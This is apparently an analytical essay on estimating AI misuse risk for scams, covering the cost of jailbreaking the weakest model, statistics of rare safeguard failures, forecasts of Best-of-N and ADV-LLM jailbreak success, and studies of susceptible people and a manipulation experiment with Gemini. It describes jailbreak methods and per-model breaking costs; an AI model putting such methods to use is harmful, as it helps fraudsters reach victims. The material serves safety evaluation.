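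The models date from 2025 or earlier, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. According to the Institute's trends report, basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals, and the developer can't fix copies that others already have. Someone who removed the refusals from a current model would get a far more capable assistant than either of the uncensored models in the fraud evaluation.

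### The price of the weakest model

If getting past provider j's safeguards takes effort c_j, an attacker who can use any provider and knows these values needs only the smallest c_j among the models that are good enough for the task, rather than the average.

In the FAR.AI test, breaking a model's safeguards cost more than $7,000 on average, but an attacker could choose the weakest model, Grok 4.5, and spend only $58. That would still be true if Anthropic and OpenAI made their safeguards ten times as expensive to break. If xAI brought Grok 4.5 up to the level of the strongest two models, the attacker could switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro and spend under $300. If Google also raised its model to that level, an attacker limited to these four models would have to spend more than $14,000.

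Real attackers don't always know which model is weakest, but they can try several. At Gray Swan's success rates for chemical weapons, one attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra and one on Gemini 4 Neon would have about a 7% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Most of that chance comes from the weaker safeguard. FAR.AI points out that someone who goes from model to model may also give up or attract attention.

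How capable a model must be to help a criminal depends on the crime. Almost any model can write a scam letter, so the weakest safeguards to measure are those of nearly all models, including uncensored ones. A difficult cyberattack may require one of the few most capable models, in which case only their safeguards matter, and these aren't necessarily strong. In data from a public red-team competition, the AI Security Institute found that differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The effort the developer had put into safeguards mattered most.

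### What one developer can conclude

If a developer already has strong safeguards, strengthening them may do little to reduce fraud as long as scammers have an easy alternative. The developer should also interpret its own abuse statistics carefully, because they don't count scammers who switch to other models. Suppose it shuts out all 1,000 scammers who use its model. If 700 move to a weaker model and 300 give up, abuse of the developer's service falls by 100%, but the number of scammers with AI help falls by only 30%.

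The developer's safeguards are still useful because, in this example, they stop 300 scammers. If the model can do things that no model with weaker safeguards can, its safeguards also control access to those abilities until such models catch up. The Institute's trends report describes this delay as a buffer in which governments and companies can prepare. At the current pace of open-weight models, it may last only months.

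Safeguards that are better than a competitor's aren't necessarily good enough. FAR.AI says that finding no universal jailbreak for a model doesn't certify it as secure, because the researchers tested only a selection of attacks. The weakest provider may also improve or leave the market, and attackers would then move to the next weakest.

Comparing a model with the existing level of risk, as the safety case does, can hide risk that several models create together. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and 1,000 scammers would use whichever was available. Withdrawing one model would change nothing, because all the scammers would use the other. Each company could correctly say that its model adds no risk, although the two together help 1,000 scammers who would otherwise have no AI help.

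A minimum standard for all developers would strengthen the weakest safeguards rather than the average ones. FAR.AI has published such a standard for the most capable models, based on defences that some developers already use. It could make hosted models harder to misuse, but it can't restore safeguards on open-weight models that people have already downloaded and modified.

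## What can a limited test say about rare failures?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested. If tests are drawn at random from what a safeguard will face in use, finding no failures limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the safeguard never fails.

If each of n independent tests fails with probability p, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty:

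upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The same equation gave the attacker 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of success, but here the unknown is p instead of n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the warning for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. None of the published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations they examined reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

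The next table applies the rule to a scammer who makes 50,000 attempts.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the success rate | Expected successes in 50,000 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.05 |

To show that a scammer who writes to 50,000 people can expect at most one victim, a researcher would have to send the same message to 150,000 people without deceiving any of them. The two large workplace studies of phishing had fewer than 20,000 participants each. Tests on people can therefore measure common failures but can't rule out rare ones that matter in a mass mailing.

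Tests of AI systems can be much larger, but showing a failure rate below one in a million still takes three million requests without a failure. A safeguard that only just meets that target will nearly always fail the test, because at a rate of exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of handling all three million requests without a failure. Even at one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A developer could plan a longer test that allows one failure, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n and the number of requests needed to 4.7 million.

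### One limit for the average, another for the weakest point

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten kinds of scam request, with 300 requests of each kind, and the model refuses all 3,000. The upper limit for the average failure rate across the ten kinds is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For the kind the model handles worst, the limit is 3/300, or 1%, because only 300 requests were of that kind. A model that failed on 1% of the requests of one kind and never on the others would fit both limits.

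The developer would need 3,000 clean tests of each kind, or 30,000 in total, to lower the limit for the weakest kind to 0.1%. This larger test is necessary if a scammer can find the weakest kind.

The reverse mistake is to average ten separate limits of 1%, which gives 1% for the whole model, ten times the correct limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three's caution compounds in this way when people combine probabilities.

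An upper limit can also mislead someone choosing between safeguards. Suppose a company's current filter misses 0.5% of scam messages, and a new filter has missed none in 300 tests. The upper limit for the new filter is 1%, so a cautious company might keep the old one. But if all failure rates were equally plausible before the test, there is a 78% chance that the new filter is better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits may backfire when people use them in further calculations, and recommends using the full range of plausible values instead.

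### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software meets this requirement.

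They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester starts with no idea what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. However long a system has run without failing, it has an even chance of failing before it has run that long again. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, a system must therefore first be tested for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine.

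The same formula applies to requests. If a model has passed 1,000 random tests and then answers a million requests from the same source, the chance that it answers them all without a failure is about 0.1%.

A tester who already has good reason to trust the system can conclude more from the same test, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the test then contributes little to the conclusion. Someone who will test for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must more or less believe that before testing.

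A developer might base that belief on its record. If all n of its earlier products met the requirement, and the developer knew nothing about its success rate beforehand, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one in seven chance of failing. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for AI models whose abilities change with each generation.

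Finding and fixing failures improves a system, but with diminishing returns. When one military-style command and control system was tested, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. That 3.6-fold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, for the same reason that the most susceptible people tend to pay first. Many faults remain that each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who patches a jailbreak can't simply add the clean tests from before the patch to those from after it.

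Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made it possible to simulate very extensive testing. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method for judging answers are reliable. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, and that they had not set a fixed number, as was commonly believed.

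In tests of AI safeguards, another AI model, the judge, usually decides which answers are harmful. If a system fails once per million requests, three million tests will contain about three failures. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would also produce about 3,000 false alarms, making the real failures hard to find. A judge that can't recognise one kind of failure is worse, because more tests don't help. If there is a 5% chance that the judge has such a blind spot, no number of tests without a flagged failure can raise confidence in the safeguard much above 95%.

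### Few people, many tests

A random sample of 100 people from the invented population often includes none of the susceptible 1%. A sample needs 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. For a group that makes up a share g of the population, the sample needs about 3/g people for the same chance.

Testing one susceptible person reveals little, since even that person ignores a message four times out of five. A sample of about 1,570 people has a 95% chance of including at least ten susceptible people. If two of those ten fell for a message, the 95% confidence interval for the group's susceptibility would run from about 3% to 56%.

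Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers may prefer to test fewer people more often. But repeated tests of one person are partly the same observation. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which the repetition increases the variance of an estimated average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tests per person and ρ is the correlation between two tests of the same person. If everyone is equally susceptible, ρ is 0 and testing the same person again is as informative as testing someone new. Repeat tests add no information when ρ is 1, which happens if each person always reacts in the same way. In the invented population, ρ is about 0.13.

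The next table compares three ways of running 1,000 tests on that population.

| People | Tests of each | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent tests | Chance that no susceptible person takes part | Chance that no test succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 458 | 37% | 15% |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 71 | 90% | 33% |

The true average susceptibility is 0.299%, just under the upper limit that the rule of three gives for 1,000 clean tests. A clean result is unlikely with 1,000 different people, as the rule requires, but it happens a third of the time with only ten. A researcher who got a clean result from ten people and applied the rule of three to 1,000 tests would be far too confident.

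Calculating the design effect from the results doesn't reliably solve this problem. If the sample contains no susceptible people, its members are all alike, so ρ comes out near zero and the correction disappears when the researcher needs it most.

Among the university employees who received test phishing emails, ρ was about 0.11 if lasting differences between people explain the whole gap in click rates between those who had just clicked and those who hadn't, and lower if they explain only part of it. At 0.11, ten emails to the same employee give about as much information as five emails to different employees.

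### Forecasting from the worst requests

Counting failures doesn't distinguish between requests that got harmless answers, although some may have been much more likely than others to get a harmful one. One request may have a one in a billion chance of getting a harmful answer and another a one in a thousand chance, but a single answer to each will probably be harmless. Jones and colleagues use these differences in probability to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test.

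They first measure the elicitation probability p of every request in the test and convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out the probabilities near zero. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't produce an impossible value.

The method then relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given value falls roughly in a straight line once the value is high enough. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way:

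log(share of requests with a higher score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the score of the worst request among 100,000, they use the extended line to find the score that only one request in 100,000 should exceed.

In an invented example, the best request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the best in 1,000 has one of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests.

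| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failures. But if 100,000 users sent one request each, somebody would probably send one that produces a harmful answer 1.7% of the time. Anyone who copied that request and sent it about 180 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

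To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They sent these to two Claude models and to versions of both from before safety training. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would answer with one particular sentence. They calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words, without sampling any answers, so they could measure probabilities far too small to observe by repeated sampling.

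Forecasts of the worst request among 90,000, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and forecast lengths, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the worst request in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it in 72% of cases because the many requests that hardly ever work determine the shape of the curve.

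Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, so the comparison favours the new method. But its forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50, averaged on a logarithmic scale, compared with 250 for the bell curve. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of forecast it has. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 requests cut the typical error about fivefold.

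A real attacker would accept any wording of the answer, so in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each request and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%. Counting answers this way is more realistic but requires a lot of sampling, since 10,000 requests with 100 answers each come to a million answers.

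The researchers also tested whether the forecasts could help a red team choose between buying many requests from a cheap model and fewer from a better one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The method is therefore more useful for spotting large differences than for estimating the exact risk.

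### From a hundred attempts to ten thousand

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when people send a growing number of different requests. An attacker may instead keep trying to get an answer to the same request. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues showed how well this works using Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a program randomly changes letters and capitals in a request until one version gets through. Feng and colleagues repeated the attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and estimated from a fitted curve that it would succeed on about 5% of requests with one attempt each. With 1,000 attempts per request, they measured a success rate of 98%.

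Measuring success within 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of computing. Feng and colleagues predict it from about 100 attempts. Under their beta distribution, the share of requests that resist all N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α), so a forecast needs only the measured success within n attempts and an estimate of α from the same data.

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

This is called the anchored estimator because it starts from a measured point on the curve. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and α is 0.4. For 10,000 attempts, (100/10,000)^0.4 is about 0.16. The share of requests on which the attack fails drops from 40% to 40% × 0.16, or about 6%, so the attack is estimated to succeed on about 94% of requests within 10,000 attempts.

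The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. Every row of the next table starts from a 60% success rate within 100 attempts.

| α | Success within 10,000 attempts | Attempts per request for 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84% | 3.3 million |
| 0.3 | 90% | 102,000 |
| 0.4 | 94% | 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 6,400 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 1,300 |

In a remark on their formula for required attempts, Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but under that formula it grows faster when α is larger.

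The table also shows that some forecasts are more sensitive than others to errors in α. If the estimate of α could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the success rate within 10,000 attempts lies between 90% and 96%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the number of attempts needed to reach 95% could be anywhere from 6,400 to 102,000, so a developer should be cautious about using it to decide how many attempts to allow before closing an account.

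To check the estimator, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

The simpler method takes each request's observed success rate as its true one, so it counts a request as unbreakable if all 100 attempts fail. This is a mistake because, by the rule of three, zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%. A request with a true rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

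An average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but some cases were easy. In several, nearly every request had succeeded by 1,000 attempts, so any sensible method would have predicted close to 100%. In the worst case, the estimator predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The estimator also tended to predict too low. The test extended the curve only tenfold, while the worked example extends it a hundredfold.

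The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests seemed to succeed almost always or almost never. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension for requests that can never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. If 10% of the requests in the worked example were unbreakable and α for the others were still 0.4, success within 10,000 attempts would be about 85% instead of 94%, and it could never exceed 90%. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish an unbreakable request from one that works once in 10,000 times, but the difference determines the success rate that a long attack eventually reaches.

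The way attempts are divided among requests also matters. With about 800 attempts in total, predictions were better with ten attempts on each of 80 requests than with five on each of 159 or 20 on each of 40. Spreading the attempts over as many requests as possible works best for estimating an average, but estimating α takes some repeated attempts at the same request, because single attempts don't show how much the requests differ.

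The percentages in these forecasts are shares of requests. A figure of 94% within 10,000 attempts means that 94% of the harmful requests in the test set would get at least one harmful answer if an attacker tried each 10,000 times. The figure isn't a forecast of how many people would fall for a scam after 10,000 messages. The formula requires susceptibility to stay constant, but people remember earlier messages and may become more careful or more trusting.

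### Where the forecasts may not hold

All these methods assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stated the same condition for aircraft software, and added that nobody knew how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. Feng and colleagues say that their α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, and may change if the requests or the attack change.

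A developer can partly meet the condition by sampling from past traffic, because ordinary users will probably send similar requests next month. But criminals adapt, and both forecasting studies used attackers that don't learn from the answers they get. Suppose a model fails once per million ordinary requests, always on the same odd phrase. Three million random tests would find about three failures. Once somebody posts the phrase online, everyone who uses it succeeds on the first attempt, so the rate of one per million applies only to people who haven't read the post.

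Searching deliberately for failures, as red teams do, avoids some of this problem but introduces other errors. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. When a search finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts weren't a random sample. Developers therefore have reason to use random tests to estimate how often ordinary use leads to harm, and deliberate searches to find what a determined attacker could exploit.

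Repeated tests can also fail to be independent. AI models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, a model should in theory always give the same answer to the same request. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chipmaker Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Repeated answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. Sending Haiku 4.5 the same request a hundred times at that setting would therefore provide little more information than sending it once.

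The evidence also comes from old or small models. Jones and colleagues used the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, and Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Current systems add filters and account monitoring, which could make more requests unbreakable or cause attempts to fail together. Either would change the shape of the curves. The formulas may still work, but a developer would have to refit them to the whole system, including those safeguards.

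Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond the test, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would be a millionfold extension. They expect the line to continue, but checking this would take more requests than they could run. They suggest that a developer could keep checking after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in its real traffic as an early warning.

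### At least once or every time

Success within N attempts is the right measure for a scammer who needs one letter, but it can be the wrong one for someone who runs automated conversations with hundreds of victims and needs the model to comply every time. If a request works with probability p, it works in all k attempts with probability p^k. A request that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

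The fits by Feng and colleagues show how much this matters for comparing attacks. The next table compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge. One uses ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that gets other models to comply when it is added to a request. The other randomly changes letters. The middle row was measured, and the other two were calculated from the fitted beta distributions.

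| Share of requests on which the attack succeeds | ADV-LLM | Random changes to letters |
|---|---|---|
| With one attempt | 27% | 15% |
| At least once in 1,000 attempts | 75% | 93% |
| Ten times in a row | 9% | 0.3% |

The random changes eventually get through on more requests than ADV-LLM does, because few requests resist them completely (α is 0.37, against 0.16 for ADV-LLM). But they hardly ever produce a request that works reliably. They are the better tool for a scammer who wants a single letter and can make 1,000 attempts unnoticed, while ADV-LLM is better for someone who needs steady help or gets only one attempt before the company closes the account.

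Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if a judge rates it harmful in all k evaluations. Across eleven combinations of attack, model and judge, raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. They conclude that published success rates are too high.

In their results, however, the success rate fell as k increased because the judge gave different verdicts on the same borderline answers, so the drop is weak evidence of whether the attack itself would work again. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, the success rate didn't fall as k increased. All the models they attacked were open-weight models with fairly weak safeguards, and they used only ten prompts for at least part of the experiment.

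Suppose seven of ten answers are clearly harmful, and the judge is equally likely to call each of the other three harmful or harmless. One round of judging gives a success rate between 70% and 100%. If the judge scores every answer ten times, the rate is almost certainly 100% when one harmful verdict is enough to count an answer as harmful, and almost certainly 70% when all ten verdicts must be harmful. Setting the judge's temperature to zero would make the score repeatable, but the judge could then be wrong about the same three answers every time.

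## How can susceptible people be represented in a test without harming them?

A random sample of 299 people will probably include at least one of the susceptible 1% in the invented population, but only if susceptible people are as easy to recruit as everyone else. The researcher then has to find out how the susceptible people react to a scam without costing them money or causing them distress.

### From the request to the click

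Heiding and Lermen ran one of the few studies that test both the AI system and the people who receive its messages. They gave six models 40 prompts each, ten in each of four categories. In the first, the user asked openly for a phishing email. In the second, the user posed as a figure such as a university researcher. In the third, the user requested a deceptive message, such as a grandchild's urgent plea for money, without mentioning a crime. In the fourth, the user announced that all safety filters were off. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. The other four models each complied with at least 70% of the prompts in at least one category.

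The researchers then recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and sent each one to three AI-written emails. Twelve of the 268 emails (4.5%) led to a click, each by a different person, so 11.1% of the volunteers clicked (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 18.4%).

| Developer of the model | Emails | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
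|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 4.5% to 16.4% |
| xAI | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1.2% to 10.1% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.8% to 21.8% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| OpenAI | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 10.4% |

(The published counts for the models add up to 269, one more than the stated total.)

Emails from Meta's model got two thirds of the clicks, but all five intervals overlap. The emails also followed different templates, so a tempting offer could explain part of the difference. Multiplying the two success rates wouldn't give the chance that a request leads to a click, because the emails came from jailbreaks similar to those in the test of the models, not from the 240 answers themselves.

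The study had no younger comparison group, so it can't show whether older people are more susceptible. Clicks also don't measure losses, because someone who follows a link for a free coffee may still refuse to type in a card number. The researchers think the volunteers may have been more cautious because they knew they were in a study on emails and received several within a few days.

Each click opened a page that explained the study. This protects people but ends the measurement, because someone who has just learned about the test will read the next email differently. The study therefore can't distinguish a person who would click once from one who would click every time. In the mail-fraud records, people who paid repeatedly supplied most of the scammers' revenue, and a test with immediate disclosure can't identify them.

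### A call from an agency that doesn't exist

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, tested people who didn't know they were being tested. They invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 members of a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area. Their average age was 85.6, and 82 of them had dementia. In October and November 2021, each person was due to get two letters about suspicious activity on their benefits file and two phone calls from a live agent. The 223 people with a known email address also got emails.

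Of the 644 people, 441 neither answered the calls nor rang the number in the letter. Another 97 spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave no personal information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) engaged without scepticism or gave personal information. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and almost 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The 16.4% combines susceptibility with exposure. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 52% engaged without scepticism. Separating people with and without dementia shows how much this matters:

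| | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 82 | 562 |
| Spoke to the agent | 19 (23%) | 184 (33%) |
| Engaged without scepticism | 15 | 91 |
| As a share of those who spoke to the agent | 79% | 49% |
| As a share of the whole group | 18% | 16% |

People with dementia were less likely to speak to the agent but much more likely to trust it when they did, so the two groups have almost the same overall rate. Only 19 people with dementia spoke to the agent, and 15 of them (79%) gave in, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 91%. If a more persistent caller had reached all 82 people with dementia and the same share had given in, there would have been 65 successes instead of 15. But the people who didn't answer may have been too ill to respond to any call.

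Yu and colleagues counted some harmless behaviour as success, such as calmly confirming that an address hadn't changed. But the agent used none of the pressure that real scammers apply, and the agency's name was unfamiliar. Participants had 16 years of education on average and 92% were White, so the rates may not apply to other older Americans.

The experiment also shows that asking people about past fraud is a poor way to find the susceptible ones. Only 7% of those who engaged without scepticism had reported being a victim of fraud, compared with 13% of the sceptics, and the difference could be due to chance.

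### Who never gets into the sample

Selection bias arises when the way researchers recruit people is related to what they want to measure. For example, a computer club attracts older people who are comfortable with computers. In *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*, Gavett, Zhao and colleagues (2017) recruited only people without cognitive impairment, mostly from a pool of psychology students and a register of volunteers for research on ageing.

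More recent tests of scam protection have similar gaps. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a Korean experiment with warnings during scam calls, balanced its 98 participants by age, but only from 20 to 59. The larger of two user studies in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) had 100 participants, none of them 65 or older.

A stable average is weak evidence that excluding a group did not harm the findings. If Yu and colleagues had left out everyone with dementia, their overall rate would have fallen only from 16.4% to 16.2%, but nobody would have learned that these people gave in four times out of five once the caller got through.

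### Other ways to include them

Each method leaves out something different:

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling and reweighting | High-risk groups and the population average | People whom researchers can't recruit |
| Simulated attack, immediate disclosure | First click or first disclosure in daily life | Repeated success and actual losses |
| Simulated attack, later debriefing | Repeated responses by one person | Actual losses |
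| Ratings of scam messages | What people find believable | What they would do |
| Scammers' and banks' records | Real payments, including repeated ones | Most people who resisted, and scams that don't exist yet |
| People simulated by language models | How an AI system treats different users | How many real people would fall for a scam |

Oversampling means recruiting a larger share of the sample from a high-risk group than its share of the population, then giving each of its members less weight in the average. Suppose 5% of the invented population belongs to a recognisable group in which one person in ten is susceptible, and this group contains half of all susceptible people. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 50 group members and about ten susceptible people in total. If researchers instead recruited 500 people from the group and 500 from everyone else, the sample would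 include about 53 susceptible people.

The unweighted success rate in that sample would be about 1.1%, nearly four times the population rate. Weighting the high-risk group at 5% and everyone else at 95% corrects it to 0.3%. The estimate for the high-risk group becomes much more precise because it now comes from 500 people instead of 50. The estimate for the whole population becomes slightly less precise (a standard error of 0.19 percentage points instead of 0.17) because fewer people represent the other 95%.

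Reweighting works only if the recruited members of a group resemble those who were not recruited, and it cannot represent a group with nobody in the sample. It also requires knowing which groups to oversample, but *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* describes research on what makes people susceptible as "just emerging".

Researchers can test the same person with simulated attacks for longer if they delay the debriefing. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* (2024), Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two fake phishing emails a day for 30 days. Older participants were more susceptible on average, but they also differed more from one another. However, the score only recorded whether a person ever opened an email, ever clicked on a link and ever entered information. Someone who clicked on one email out of 60 scored the same for clicking as someone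 who clicked on 40, although the researchers had the data to tell them apart.

The same people also rated 40 emails as safe or suspicious in the laboratory. Those who told them apart better were less susceptible at home, but the correlation was weak (−0.21), so the laboratory score explains only about 4% of the variation in behaviour. Rating scams is safe enough for almost anyone. *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (Beach, Czaja and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 720 White, African-American and Hispanic people aged 60 and over that includes ratings of six scam scenarios. But ratings can't replace a test of behaviour. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), in which participants knowingly judged simulated phishing messages, does not estimate how often real phishing succeeds.

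Researchers can study records of real fraud without deceiving anyone, and the records include people who would never volunteer for a study. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues recommend using public records to correct for unreported fraud, and irregular bank transactions to predict who is at risk. Banks also see some failed attempts, such as the payment the bank declined for one of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers, but they don't see the messages that customers ignored. Records are most useful for calibrating a test. If a simulated attack produces no repeat victims and a bank's records contain many, the test probably missed them or stopped too soon.

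### Do simulated people vary enough?

Language models can simulate thousands of scam victims without putting anyone at risk, but to represent susceptible people, they would have to reproduce the full variation in human behaviour, not just the average.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared models' answers with those of real people in four collections of surveys and experiments. The models predicted individual participants' answers from descriptions of them. The average predictions followed the average human answers fairly well. But in three of the four collections, the typical standard deviation of the predictions was only 49%, 58% or 63% of that of the human answers. In the fourth, which used four questions from a political survey, it was 99%.

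A narrower spread greatly reduces the share of people at the extremes. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and the 1% of people with the highest values are susceptible to a scam. If simulated people have the right average but only 63% of the spread, about one in 9,000 of them would be susceptible. A sample of 1,000 simulated people would therefore probably include no susceptible ones, compared with about ten in a sample of 1,000 real people.

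The predictions also poorly matched how lopsided the human answers to each question were, even after allowing for the predictions' narrower spread. This matters for fraud if most people are almost immune and a few are very susceptible, because that distribution is extremely lopsided.

Further training on human answers raised the spread in one collection from 63% to 93% of the human value, but the model became worse at predicting which person would give which unusual answer. Such a simulation might produce the right number of susceptible people but make the wrong people susceptible. It could therefore mislead an evaluator who used it to test whether a warning helps lonely people or people with poor memory.

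The surveys in this comparison weren't about scams, but other research supports the same conclusion. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) cites findings that simulated answers within each demographic group are strikingly alike. A model told many times to play an 80-year-old may therefore give much the same answers each time. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that models asked to speak as members of a group tend to answer as outsiders expect the group to answer. It also reports that experimental effects are larger on average in simulations than in people, so a warning may seem more effective in a simulation than it is with real people.

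Evaluators can avoid the narrow spread by writing susceptible characters themselves, as Squire did with the credulous buyer. But then the evaluator decides how many there are and how credulously they act. With one of Squire's models, the result for each type of buyer was all or nothing, a much cruder pattern than any in the studies of real people. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also sets models against models, acknowledges that such simulations can't capture the diversity of human behaviour.

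### Large experiments on manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could sway real people. The 10,101 participants, recruited through crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India, made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read static cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. For half of these participants, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

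In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet it often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally under both instructions. Counting manipulative tactics in a model's output therefore can't replace a test on people. Simulated conversations weren't a good substitute either, because the model used more manipulative tactics with simulated participants than with real ones.

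The results differed clearly between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. But a participant's country doesn't show how susceptible they are, and Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of how vulnerable people are exploited to future work. If crowd-workers were typical of the population, about 100 of the participants would belong to its most susceptible 1%. One conversation per person isn't enough to identify them, since someone who changed their mind may have had good reasons or might have changed it anyway.

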